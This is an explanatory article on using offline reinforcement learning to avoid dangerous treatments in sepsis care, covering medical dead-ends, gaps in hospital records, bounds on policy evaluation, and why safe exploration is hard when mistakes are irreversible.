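# Avoiding dangerous actions instead of finding the best one in safety-critical sequential decisions

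## What does it mean to avoid dangerous actions instead of choosing the best one?

Some decision systems must learn from records of people's past decisions because experiments would put lives at risk. Such systems usually aim to find the best action in each situation. A more modest aim is to identify the actions that usually end in disaster and steer the decision-maker away from them. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argued for this aim in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, using sepsis treatment in intensive care as their main example.

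Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with sepsis whose blood pressure is falling. The doctor has two main tools: intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Every four hours the doctor reads the latest measurements and sets a dose of each, possibly zero. If fluids alone cannot keep the pressure up, the patient is in septic shock. More than 40 per cent of patients in septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety.

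Researchers adopted the four-hour interval to make the records manageable, but doctors on real wards do not work to that schedule. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that ten of the thirteen earlier studies they listed used only this interval. But the uncertainty about doses is real. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that doctors do not know how much fluid an individual patient needs, when to start vasopressors or how to balance the two. Extra fluid can improve blood pressure within the hour and still harm the organs later.

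### "Give this" and "do not give these"

A computer could advise this doctor by naming a dose. The AI Clinician is the best-known system that does this. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained it on hospital records to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) built a narrower system that advises only on whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in a patient already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first one. In three outside datasets, it would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of patients, whereas the doctors started it in 31 per cent.

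A computer could also rule out some doses and leave the doctor to choose among the rest. The same calculation can be used to recommend the best option or to identify the ones to avoid. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a system that ranks twelve treatment plans by estimated risk of death. They showed some physicians the plan with the lowest risk, and others the one to three plans with the highest risk, under the heading "Options to Avoid".

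People who write medical guidelines already combine advice on what to do with advice on what to avoid. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving at least 30 millilitres of salt solution per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. If the patient's tissues still lack blood flow after that, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, based on low-certainty evidence. It recommends against starch-based fluids with high certainty. A doctor can therefore know that starch is wrong for this patient without knowing how much salt solution is right. Not every prohibition has such firm support, however, and the advice against the drug terlipressin rests on low-certainty evidence.

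### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and its vocabulary fits the case closely.

The *state* is the system's representation of the patient's situation. Fatemi and colleagues started from 44 variables, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood lactate, and averaged the measurements over each four-hour window. A single window shows little about how a patient's condition is changing, so they trained a neural network to compress the history of measurements and treatments into 64 numbers, which are the state. If a doctor noticed something at the bedside but nobody recorded it, the system can take it into account only if it is reflected in the other measurements.

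An *action* is a choice open to the doctor in that state; in medicine the usual word is *treatment*. Here it is a pair of doses. With five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor there are 25 possible pairs. For a four-hour step, the levels of Sun and Tang work out as follows:

| Level | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
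| 2 | 500 mL to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 mL to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It can put all the probability on one dose or spread it over several. The *behaviour policy* is the policy followed by whoever made the recorded decisions, in this case the hospital's doctors. Nobody wrote that policy down, so researchers have to estimate it. Sun and Tang did this by finding the most similar recorded states and counting how often the doctors chose each action there. If 60 of the 100 nearest cases received a little fluid and no vasopressor, the estimated probability of that action is 0.6.

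The records are *offline data*, a fixed set that the learner cannot add to by experimenting. Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 patients with sepsis from a Boston hospital, of whom 17,730 survived and 1,881 died. An action is *supported* in a state if doctors took it there often enough for researchers to estimate its consequences from the records. A supported action may still be dangerous. The AI Clinician could choose only treatments that doctors used relatively often, a restriction that excludes rare treatments whether or not they are harmful.

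A *reward* is a number that scores what happens after an action, so choosing the reward sets the goal. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival at 90 days over short-term targets such as blood pressure, reasoning that survival "is what matters to patients". The *value function* is the expected total reward after taking an action in a state and following a given policy from then on.

The value of an action depends on the actions that follow it. Suppose the reward is 1 when a patient leaves intensive care alive and 0 at every other point. If 80 of 100 patients in some state survive after a large dose of fluid followed by the ward's ordinary care, the value of that dose is 0.8. If better care after the dose would have saved 90 of them, the value of the same dose under that better policy is 0.9.

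In symbols, *s* is a state, *a* an action and π(s,a) the probability that policy π chooses *a* in *s*. Writing r₁, r₂, r₃ for the rewards after the first, second and third decisions, the value function is

Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything chance may bring, given that the patient starts in *s*, receives *a* and then gets whatever π selects. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Sun and Tang used 0.99 when training their policies, so their reward of 100 for survival counts for about 84 if it arrives after the eighteenth decision. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the values in the example above are plain probabilities of survival. A system of the "give this" kind looks for the highest Q(s,a) that any policy could achieve, written Q*(s,a), and recommends the action that attains it.

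### Dead-ends and rescue states

The last state in a patient's record is the *terminal state*. Fatemi and colleagues distinguished two kinds, discharge from intensive care and death. They used "death" to mean the last recorded point for a patient who did not survive, when death was imminent. This point can come hours or days before biological death, for instance when a patient asks for treatment to stop.

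A *dead-end* is a nonterminal state from which the bad outcome follows no matter what anyone does. This includes treatments that no doctor tried, so the death of every recorded patient in a state does not prove that it is a dead-end.

A *rescue state* is one from which at least one policy reaches the good outcome with certainty. The doctor still has to find that policy, and a wrong treatment can take the patient out of the rescue state, whereas in a dead-end every policy fails. According to Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, an account of the research for general readers, most patients are in neither state. Their chance of survival under the best possible care is between zero and one.

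The bad outcome may arrive long after the dead-end begins. Fatemi and colleagues illustrated this with Life-Gate, a small game in which a player moves around a grid and tries to reach a "life gate" before a "death gate". In one region of the grid, which acts as a trap, each step moves the player one cell towards a death gate with probability 0.7 and leaves the player in place with probability 0.3, whichever move the player chooses. A player seven cells from the gate therefore takes about ten steps on average to reach it. The player can see their position but not the trap's boundary, and keeps choosing moves that have no effect.

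Similarly, a hospital patient's organs may be past saving while the heart still beats and the monitors show numbers that the doctor has seen other patients recover from. Treatment continues, and the patient dies many hours later. A learner that looked only at the last treatment before death would attribute the death to a decision that changed nothing. The decision that mattered came earlier, at the last state from which the patient could still have recovered, which is when a warning would be most useful.

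### The argument of 2021

With these terms in place, the argument of Fatemi and colleagues has four steps.

1. To know which treatment is best in a given state, one must know how every available treatment would turn out, and that includes the outcomes of the treatments that follow it. For the septic patient there are 25 options now and 25 more at the next decision, and the value of a dose today depends on what the doctor does with the later ones.
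2. Limited records cannot supply this knowledge. Doctors used only some of the options in any one state, and nobody may try out the others on patients to fill the gaps.
3. The same records may nevertheless contain enough cases of one particular treatment, in similar states, to show that it usually ends badly.
4. A policy should therefore limit that treatment in that state, even though the best treatment remains unknown.

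Fatemi and colleagues describe this as a shift from finding the best possible treatment to "mindful avoidance of dangerous ones".

Doctors can avoid a dangerous treatment without knowing which treatment is best. Suppose they used only five of the 25 dose pairs for patients in some state. Four had mixed results, but after the fifth, nine in ten patients went into a decline that no later treatment could have reversed. Although the records don't show whether the best pair is one of the other four or one of the 20 that nobody tried, someone who accepts the argument will still restrict the fifth.

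"Ends badly" here means that the treatment leads to a dead-end or to immediate death, rather than to a setback from which later care could bring the patient back. To "limit" a treatment is to cap how often it may be chosen, and the cap falls as the risk rises. Under the paper's "security condition", a treatment with at least an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death may be chosen at most 20 per cent of the time. Only a treatment that is certain to end that way is ruled out completely. Fatemi and colleagues meant the results to help doctors shorten the list of options and to draw their attention to patients in danger. They warned against using the system alone or as a substitute for an expert.

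### Where the idea came from

The idea of dead-ends came from automated planning, where the planner usually has a full model of the world and looks for the most efficient route to a goal. The standard theory assumed that the goal was reachable from everywhere. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) dropped that assumption in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, whose examples include a Mars rover and an aircraft flying into a storm. They defined a dead-end as a state from which the probability of reaching the goal is zero whatever the planner does, and asked whether a planner should accept a higher risk of failure in exchange for a more efficient plan. For climbers on Everest, they favoured maximising the chance of success first, then choosing the most efficient plan that achieves it. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*,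 studied dead-ends for a learner that has no model and must explore by trial and error. Such a learner can waste much of its training by repeatedly entering dead-ends, especially when the reward is far away. As a remedy, they introduced the security condition and used a learned value function to cap the probability with which any exploration policy may choose a risky action. Their tests included the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where losing a life wastes only computing time. The 2021 paper applied the condition to hospital records, where the learner has no model and cannot explore.

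## Why can past records fail to show which action is best?

The 2021 argument starts from the claim that hospital records cannot show which treatment is best. This could mean that they never can, or only that they often cannot, depending on the patient's state, the treatments being compared and the records available. There are three separate reasons to doubt that records can show this: doctors may not have tried the best treatment, small errors may add up over a long course of care, and a learner that picks the treatment with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance.

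### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) review the theory of learning from fixed data in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. They give the example of a mediocre doctor who always uses the same treatment for a certain kind of patient. No matter how many of these patients the hospital sees, its records contain only the results of that one treatment.

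Suppose the doctor's usual dose saves 80 per cent of patients, and an untried dose might save either 95 per cent or 5 per cent. The records are identical in both cases, so any learning rule must choose the untried dose with the same probability *p* in both. If the untried dose is the better one, the rule falls short of the best result by 15(1 − *p*) percentage points. If it is the worse one, the shortfall is 75*p*. The worst-case shortfall is smallest at *p* = 1/6, where it is 12.5 points in either case, and more records of the usual dose would not reduce it.

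Real doctors vary their treatment more than this, but the records still have large gaps. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a simulated intensive care unit from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database. They grouped similar measurements into states and used the familiar 25 pairs of fluid and vasopressor doses. They estimated the consequences of an action only if doctors had taken it more than 20 times in that state. The second version of the simulation has 713 states in which the patient is still under treatment, which gives 17,825 combinations of state and action. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that only 2,238 of these meet the threshold, an average of about three of the 25 dose pairs per state.

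A gap in the records does no harm if the missing treatment is a poor one. Yin and colleagues explain that a learner can, in principle, find a best policy as long as the records cover every state and action that the policy would use. But the records alone do not show whether the doctors tried the best treatments.

### Errors that build up over a sequence

The value of a dose includes the effects of all the doses that follow. For the best policy, leaving out discounting,

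Q\*(s,a) = E[r + max Q\*(s′,a′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the patient's next state and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there. An estimate of today's value therefore contains an estimate of the next decision's value, which contains an estimate of the one after that. Suppose each step adds an error of up to two percentage points in the chance of survival. Over 18 four-hour decisions, or three days of care, the errors can reach 36 points if they all lean the same way. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause, such as a symptom that nobody recorded, may not.

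Researchers can avoid this chain of estimates by looking at patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. The general method, importance sampling, weights each patient by the probability of their treatments under the new policy divided by the probability of those treatments under the behaviour policy. But the weights multiply from one decision to the next. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at each of 18 decisions, only one patient in 262,144 would match the recommendations throughout. Fatemi and colleagues had 19,611 patients, so they would probably have no match. If they did have one, the result would depend entirely on whether that patient survived.

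Yin and colleagues call this exponential growth the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of decisions. Methods that pool all the patients who pass through the same state can avoid it. Their average squared error grows only with the square of the horizon, provided that the records cover the policy's choices. However, pooling treats patients in the same state as interchangeable even when they differ in some way that matters.

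### Why the highest estimate is often a lucky one

The maximum in the formula creates another problem. Suppose that in one state, doctors gave one dose to 400 patients and 340 survived. The estimated survival rate of 85 per cent is probably close to the true rate. They also gave each of ten other doses to five patients, and the true survival rate for each of these doses is 60 per cent.

The chance that all five patients survive on any particular rare dose is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. The chance that this happens with at least one of the ten rare doses is about 55 per cent. When it does, a learner that picks the dose with the highest estimate will value that dose at 1.0 and recommend it over one that saves 85 patients in 100, although it saves only 60. The learner will also overvalue any earlier treatment that leads to this state.

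Requiring more cases helps. With 21 patients on each rare dose, the chance that at least one of the ten doses beats 0.85 falls to about 10 per cent. Choudhary and colleagues raised the threshold from the AI Clinician's 5 cases to 20 for a similar reason. However, a higher threshold also leaves more actions unsupported. Another remedy, called pessimism, lowers estimates that rest on few cases.

Alif and colleagues saw rankings reverse in this way on a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. They estimated a model from 2,000 simulated hospital stays. In that model, five learning methods averaged 0.444 to 0.453 and a sixth averaged 0.440. On the simulator itself, the sixth did best, scoring 0.431 against 0.364 to 0.422 for the other five. All six used only supported actions, so the whole reversal came from errors in estimating the effects of treatments that the simulated doctors had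 given.

### How many records would be enough?

Statisticians have worked out a minimum. The result that Yin and colleagues present assumes a finite number of states and actions, *n* recorded patients with *H* decisions each, and a bounded reward at every decision. It also assumes that at each step the doctors' policy produces every reachable combination of state and action with probability at least *d*. Under these conditions, no method can guarantee that its policy will come closer to the best one than a constant times

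√(H³ / (n·d)).

This is a worst-case bound, and known methods match it. A hospital would need four times as many patients to halve the guaranteed shortfall, and eight times as many to keep the same guarantee over twice as many decisions.

The rarest combination determines *d*, so *d* can be no larger than one divided by the number of combinations, which is 1/17,825 in a problem the size of ICU-Sepsis. Even if the doctors had spread their 17,000 patients evenly across the combinations, each combination would have about one case at each step.

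Sepsis is probably easier than the worst case. If the only reward is survival, given once at the end, the main term in Yin and colleagues' guarantee for a pessimistic method grows with the square root of *H* instead of its three-halves power. Researchers can also assume that a treatment works the same way on the first day as on the third and pool the cases, as Choudhary and colleagues did. Both reduce the number of patients needed per combination, but neither helps with a combination that never occurs in the records.

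### How much can the gaps hide?

Anyone who builds a simulated ward from patient records must decide what happens when a policy chooses an unsupported action, meaning a treatment that the records do not cover. Choudhary and colleagues made such an action behave like the average of the supported actions in the same state. This lets standard software run without giving it real access to unsupported treatments. Their package also offers a rule under which any unsupported action leads directly to death. They warned against using the simulation to guide medical practice.

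Alif and colleagues measured the effect of this choice. Under the averaging rule, a policy that picks doses at random saves 78.0 per cent of simulated patients, and the clinicians' policy saves 78.2 per cent. Under the death rule, the random policy saves 0.8 per cent and the clinicians' policy saves 41.6 per cent. The clinicians' figure falls because in nearly half of all stays their policy chooses, at some point, a treatment that was rare for the patient's state at the time.

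Alif and colleagues proved that the two rules can serve as limits, though neither figure is a forecast for a real ward. No outcome is worse than death, so treating every unsupported action as fatal cannot raise a policy's survival rate. The death rule therefore gives a lower bound on that rate, whatever the unsupported actions would really do.

The averaging rule gives an upper bound only under an assumption that they call "no hidden benefit". Roughly, giving an unsupported treatment once and then continuing with the policy must be no better than giving the average supported treatment in its place. If L is the policy's survival rate under the death rule, U its rate under the averaging rule and J its true rate, then

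L ≤ J ≤ U.

The interval is never wider than *p*, the probability that the policy chooses an unsupported action at least once during a stay. Without the assumption, the upper bound rises to L + *p*, which treats every unsupported action as a certain cure. For the clinicians, this is 0.416 + 0.476 = 0.892. One policy is certain to beat another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. All of this assumes that the estimates for supported actions are correct.

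The table gives the intervals for eight policies. BCQ, IQL and CQL are standard methods of learning from offline data. A "masked" policy can choose only supported actions, and a "projected" one moves any probability on unsupported actions to supported ones. An "unmasked" policy can choose any action.

| Policy | Chance of using an unsupported action during a stay | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
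|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy limited to supported actions | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, masked | 0 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unmasked | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| IQL, projected | 0 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| IQL, unmasked | 0.015 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| CQL, unmasked | 0.036 | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Clinicians | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 0.989 | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

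Under the averaging rule, the masked and unmasked versions of BCQ look almost equally good, but the intervals show a large difference in what is known about them. Unmasked BCQ might save only 70.5 per cent of patients, and Alif and colleagues could not establish that it beats any of the other 18 policies they compared. The masked version is certain to beat it only if there is no hidden benefit.

The best policy limited to supported actions beats unmasked BCQ without that assumption. But it is not certain to beat the clinicians, or even random dosing, because the rare treatments those policies use might all be cures. Nobody believes that about random dosing, but they disbelieve it because of medical knowledge from outside these records.

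In a larger test, Alif and colleagues applied 20 learning methods to each of 50 simulated datasets and compared the resulting policies in pairs. Among the pairs in which at least one policy might use an unsupported action, they could rank 6.6 per cent with no assumption about hidden benefit, and 46.3 per cent if they assumed there was none. The share falls to 24.9 per cent if unsupported actions may have up to a tenth of the largest hidden benefit that the records leave possible. For unmasked BCQ, that tenth is only 0.4 percentage points of survival.

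There is no true answer to check the ICU-Sepsis results against, so the researchers tested their method on the sepsis simulator. When they supplied the exact effects of supported actions, all 152,237 rankings the method certified were correct, including 41,907 that relied on the assumption. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, 10.6 per cent of the certified rankings were wrong. In a further test, they removed diabetes from the state description while the simulated physician could still see it, and 43.7 per cent were wrong. When they used error margins with a proper 95 per cent guarantee and 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays, the margins covered 94 per cent of the possible range of values, and the method could not rank any pair.

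Researchers can also use the simulator to measure how much the gaps lower the score. In the main tests, the simulated physician usually chose the best treatment, and limiting the learner to supported actions did not lower the score. In another test, the physician rarely gave vasopressors even when they would have helped. The best policy limited to supported actions then scored 0.117 below the true best, which was 0.437 on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for discharge. When the physician withheld antibiotics, the loss was 0.499. The gaps therefore lower the score most when doctors share a bad habit, and in those cases the assumption of no hidden benefit is false.

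### The AI Clinician and its critics

Choudhary and colleagues followed the AI Clinician's design closely, so the problems above are directly relevant to it too. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician's policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. They estimated the policy's value with a weighted form of importance sampling, which relies heavily on the patients whose doctors happened to agree with the system. Those patients may also have differed from the others in ways that the records do not capture. Reinforcement learning models assume that no unrecorded factor affected both treatment and outcome. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, this assumption "is rarely true".

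Later critics focused on how policies were scored. *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The learning methods' performance varied markedly with the evaluation method and with how the researchers defined the problem, and in some set-ups random policies did better. Teams also had no agreed standard for evaluation. Luo and colleagues noted that Komorowski's team used weighted importance sampling, while other teams used variants of a different estimator.

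The choice of reward can matter as much. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained models to set ventilators for patients with covid-19. They found 17,182 policies that scored well, then changed how much the score depended on short-term measurements relative to final outcomes. After the change, 44 per cent of those policies no longer performed well. These findings are good reason to distrust the claim in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022), which also rests on past records.

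Some researchers now train a simulator on past records and test their policies in it. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one based on MIMIC-III, built because the records contain outcomes only for the treatments that clinicians chose. In this simulator, choosing at random among nine dose pairs does much worse than the clinicians' policy. In ICU-Sepsis, a simulator based on the same database, random dosing does about as well as the clinicians. The two simulators use different actions and rewards, so their scores are not directly comparable. But a learned simulator has to estimate the outcomes of treatments that clinicians didn't choose, and a policy's score depends on those estimates.

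The AI Clinician has also proved hard to transfer to a new setting. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model built on intensive-care data could help earlier, in the emergency department. The team, which included Komorowski, reported difficulties, as the title indicates. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) still includes an updated version of the general approach among its baselines, and again estimates the value of each policy from past records.

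### A narrower question with more data

Choosing the best of 25 dose pairs every four hours requires a great deal of data. Past records might still be enough to answer a simpler question, and the vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues is the strongest case for this. It had only two options each hour, to start the drug or not, and doctors had often chosen each one.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used data from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. They trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, following each for up to 120 hours after shock began. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. They tested the resulting rule on 628 other Californian patients and on the three outside datasets.

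The rule would have started vasopressin earlier than the doctors did (a median of four hours after the onset of shock, rather than five) and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. In the outside datasets, the odds of death in hospital were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simpler rules, such as starting the drug once lactate passes a fixed level, did worse than the doctors. The result was consistent across the outside datasets, which is some evidence that this rule, at least, can transfer between hospitals.

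The result was less stable when the researchers changed their own analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1 (no effect). The evidence on exact timing is also limited. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin at some point, only 14 per cent received it in the hour that the rule recommended.

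Unrecorded differences between patients are a more serious worry. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and death by a ratio of about 1.46. They had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

Other evidence on starting vasopressin early is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes another observational analysis in which starting the drug within six hours was associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 0.69). But earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of the reinforcement learning study. The Society of Critical Care Medicine, discussing a further database study in *When to Press on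 Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, concluded that the severity of shock matters more than any time limit. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that the reinforcement learning study does not show that the method makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule on new patients, and they called for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. They largely solved the problem of missing treatments by narrowing the question, but the problem of unrecorded differences remained.

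### Never, or often not?

The strong form of the premise is false. If doctors followed a best policy often enough and recorded everything relevant, a learner can get as close to that policy as the number of patients allows. The learner doesn't need to know how every treatment would turn out, although the first step of the 2021 argument requires this. For example, if a treatment that appears often enough in the records saves 99 per cent of patients, an untried one can raise that rate by at most one percentage point.

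The weaker form of the premise holds for the sepsis problem that Fatemi and colleagues chose. With 25 dose pairs, about three of them supported by the data in a typical state, and many decisions in a row, a dataset of this size will often leave the best treatment unknown, which is enough for the argument. But the premise then has to be checked for each state and set of options. Where doctors have often used every serious alternative in comparable patients, a system may have good grounds for recommending one.

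## Why not try the untested actions to find out?

Researchers can often fill a gap in the records by collecting more data. Randomised trials are an established way to do this in medicine, but each trial compares only a handful of treatments that doctors already consider reasonable. In the ICU-Sepsis simulation, it could take about 327,000 doses to bring every unsupported combination of state and action up to the required 21 cases. Doctors probably had good reasons for avoiding many of those combinations.

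A learning system might need fewer trials if it chose its own experiments and dropped unpromising ones early. Many reinforcement learning methods work this way, and mathematicians have proved that they eventually do almost as well as the best policy. However, the proofs usually assume that the learner can recover from any mistake.

### Why the proofs need mistakes to be reversible

The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected while learning. A method succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

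To find the best policy, the learner must try each action often enough to estimate its consequences. Suppose this takes 1,000 tests, and the learner loses at most 20 steps' worth of reward recovering from a bad one. The total loss is then at most 20,000 steps' worth of reward, which is 2 per cent of a million steps and 0.2 per cent of ten million. But if one test leads to a state the learner can't recover from, it loses reward at every step from then on, and its average loss per step never approaches zero, however long it runs.

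Theorists therefore restrict the environments they consider. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) requires a finite "diameter", which is the expected time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. A trap makes the diameter infinite. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) keeps this restriction. Even *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) assumes that the learner starts in a group of states that can all be reached from one another.

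Another common approach is to restart the learner after each attempt, as a video game does after a lost life. This is why Fatemi and colleagues could let their learner explore in 2019. An intensive care unit also has restarts, in a sense, because another patient arrives after one dies. A hospital could in principle learn by trial and error, but patients would die in the process. Kosoy pointed out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that guarantees for learners that restart allow many fatal mistakes during training.

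### One action that might be a trap

A small example shows why better experimental design cannot remove the problem. Suppose a learner can choose between action A, which is safe and gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and action B, which nobody has tried. Action B may give a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or it may lead into a permanent trap with no reward.

The learner cannot tell whether B is a trap or the good action until it tries B, so the probability *q* that it ever tries B is the same in both cases. If B is a trap, the learner survives with probability 1 − *q*, so it is sure to survive only if *q* = 0. But if B is the good action, a learner that never tries it loses 0.5 at every step. More time does not help, because the learner can only find out which case it is in by trying B, which may be fatal.

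*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a harsher version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, with no safe alternative. No learner can guarantee better than an even chance of choosing correctly.

The example depends on knowing nothing about B. Someone who knows from chemistry or animal studies that B is probably harmless can reasonably try it, although they can't be certain of surviving.

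### What happens to a learner that keeps exploring

Perhaps the learner should aim for a weaker goal than low regret. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies a much weaker one, which is to eventually act optimally from whatever situation the learner has reached.

In symbols, let *h* be everything the learner has done and seen up to time *t*. Let V*(h) be the best expected future reward available from there, and V^π(h) the expected future reward under the learner's own policy, both discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if

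V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as *t* → ∞

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This goal is lenient about past mistakes. A learner stuck in a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal learner will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Their one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", rules out the learner's future value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards for ever.

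The proof first shows that the learner must keep trying every plan. Suppose it has tried a plan ten times, with poor results, and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the learner has seen so far but pays the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. The learner is required to do well in that environment too, and its actual rewards are below the maximum, so it must eventually try the plan again. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 500 tries is only 0.7 per cent, and that chance falls towards zero as the tries continue.

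Cohen and colleagues proved nearly the same result for a weaker version of the goal, which requires the shortfall to vanish only on average over time.

The danger comes from demanding eventual optimality in every computable environment, including absurd ones. The theorem does not show that all exploration is fatal, nor does it establish when disaster will come. One of the three researchers recalled wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. A hospital system can likewise give up any guarantee about worlds in which the eleventh overdose would cure the patient.

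A learner that weighs the likely gain from exploring against the likely loss may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, if that date ever comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the learner's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it should assign probability 102/103 to the date never coming. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so it stops. Whether such a learner stops early enough to be safe depends on its initial beliefs.

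### Testing only what can be undone

A learner may also be able to run only experiments it can reverse. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compared this to a novice flying a model helicopter low enough to land it safely by switching it off. They called a policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone ends the experiment, the learner can return to its starting state with probability at least δ.

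Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that is easier to compute. Their learner could explore grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and they also tested it on Martian terrain.

They also found that safety cannot always be judged one action at a time. In one of their examples, a policy that is safe at a level of 0.8 starts with the same move as a policy that is certain to end in destruction because it keeps repeating a risky step. A list of forbidden actions can therefore miss dangers that come from repetition.

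Doctors do something similar when they give a little fluid and watch the response before giving more. But this works only when the learner can judge whether an action is reversible before trying it. The learner could not use it to find out whether action B in the earlier example is a trap.

### Asking a mentor instead

Cohen and colleagues proposed leaving exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted system that chooses the action whenever the learner would otherwise explore. They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with rewards and permanent traps, using a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, the learner handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It collected more reward than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. However, the method guarantees only that exploration is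 as safe as the mentor, and the learner can still make a fatal mistake when acting on its own.

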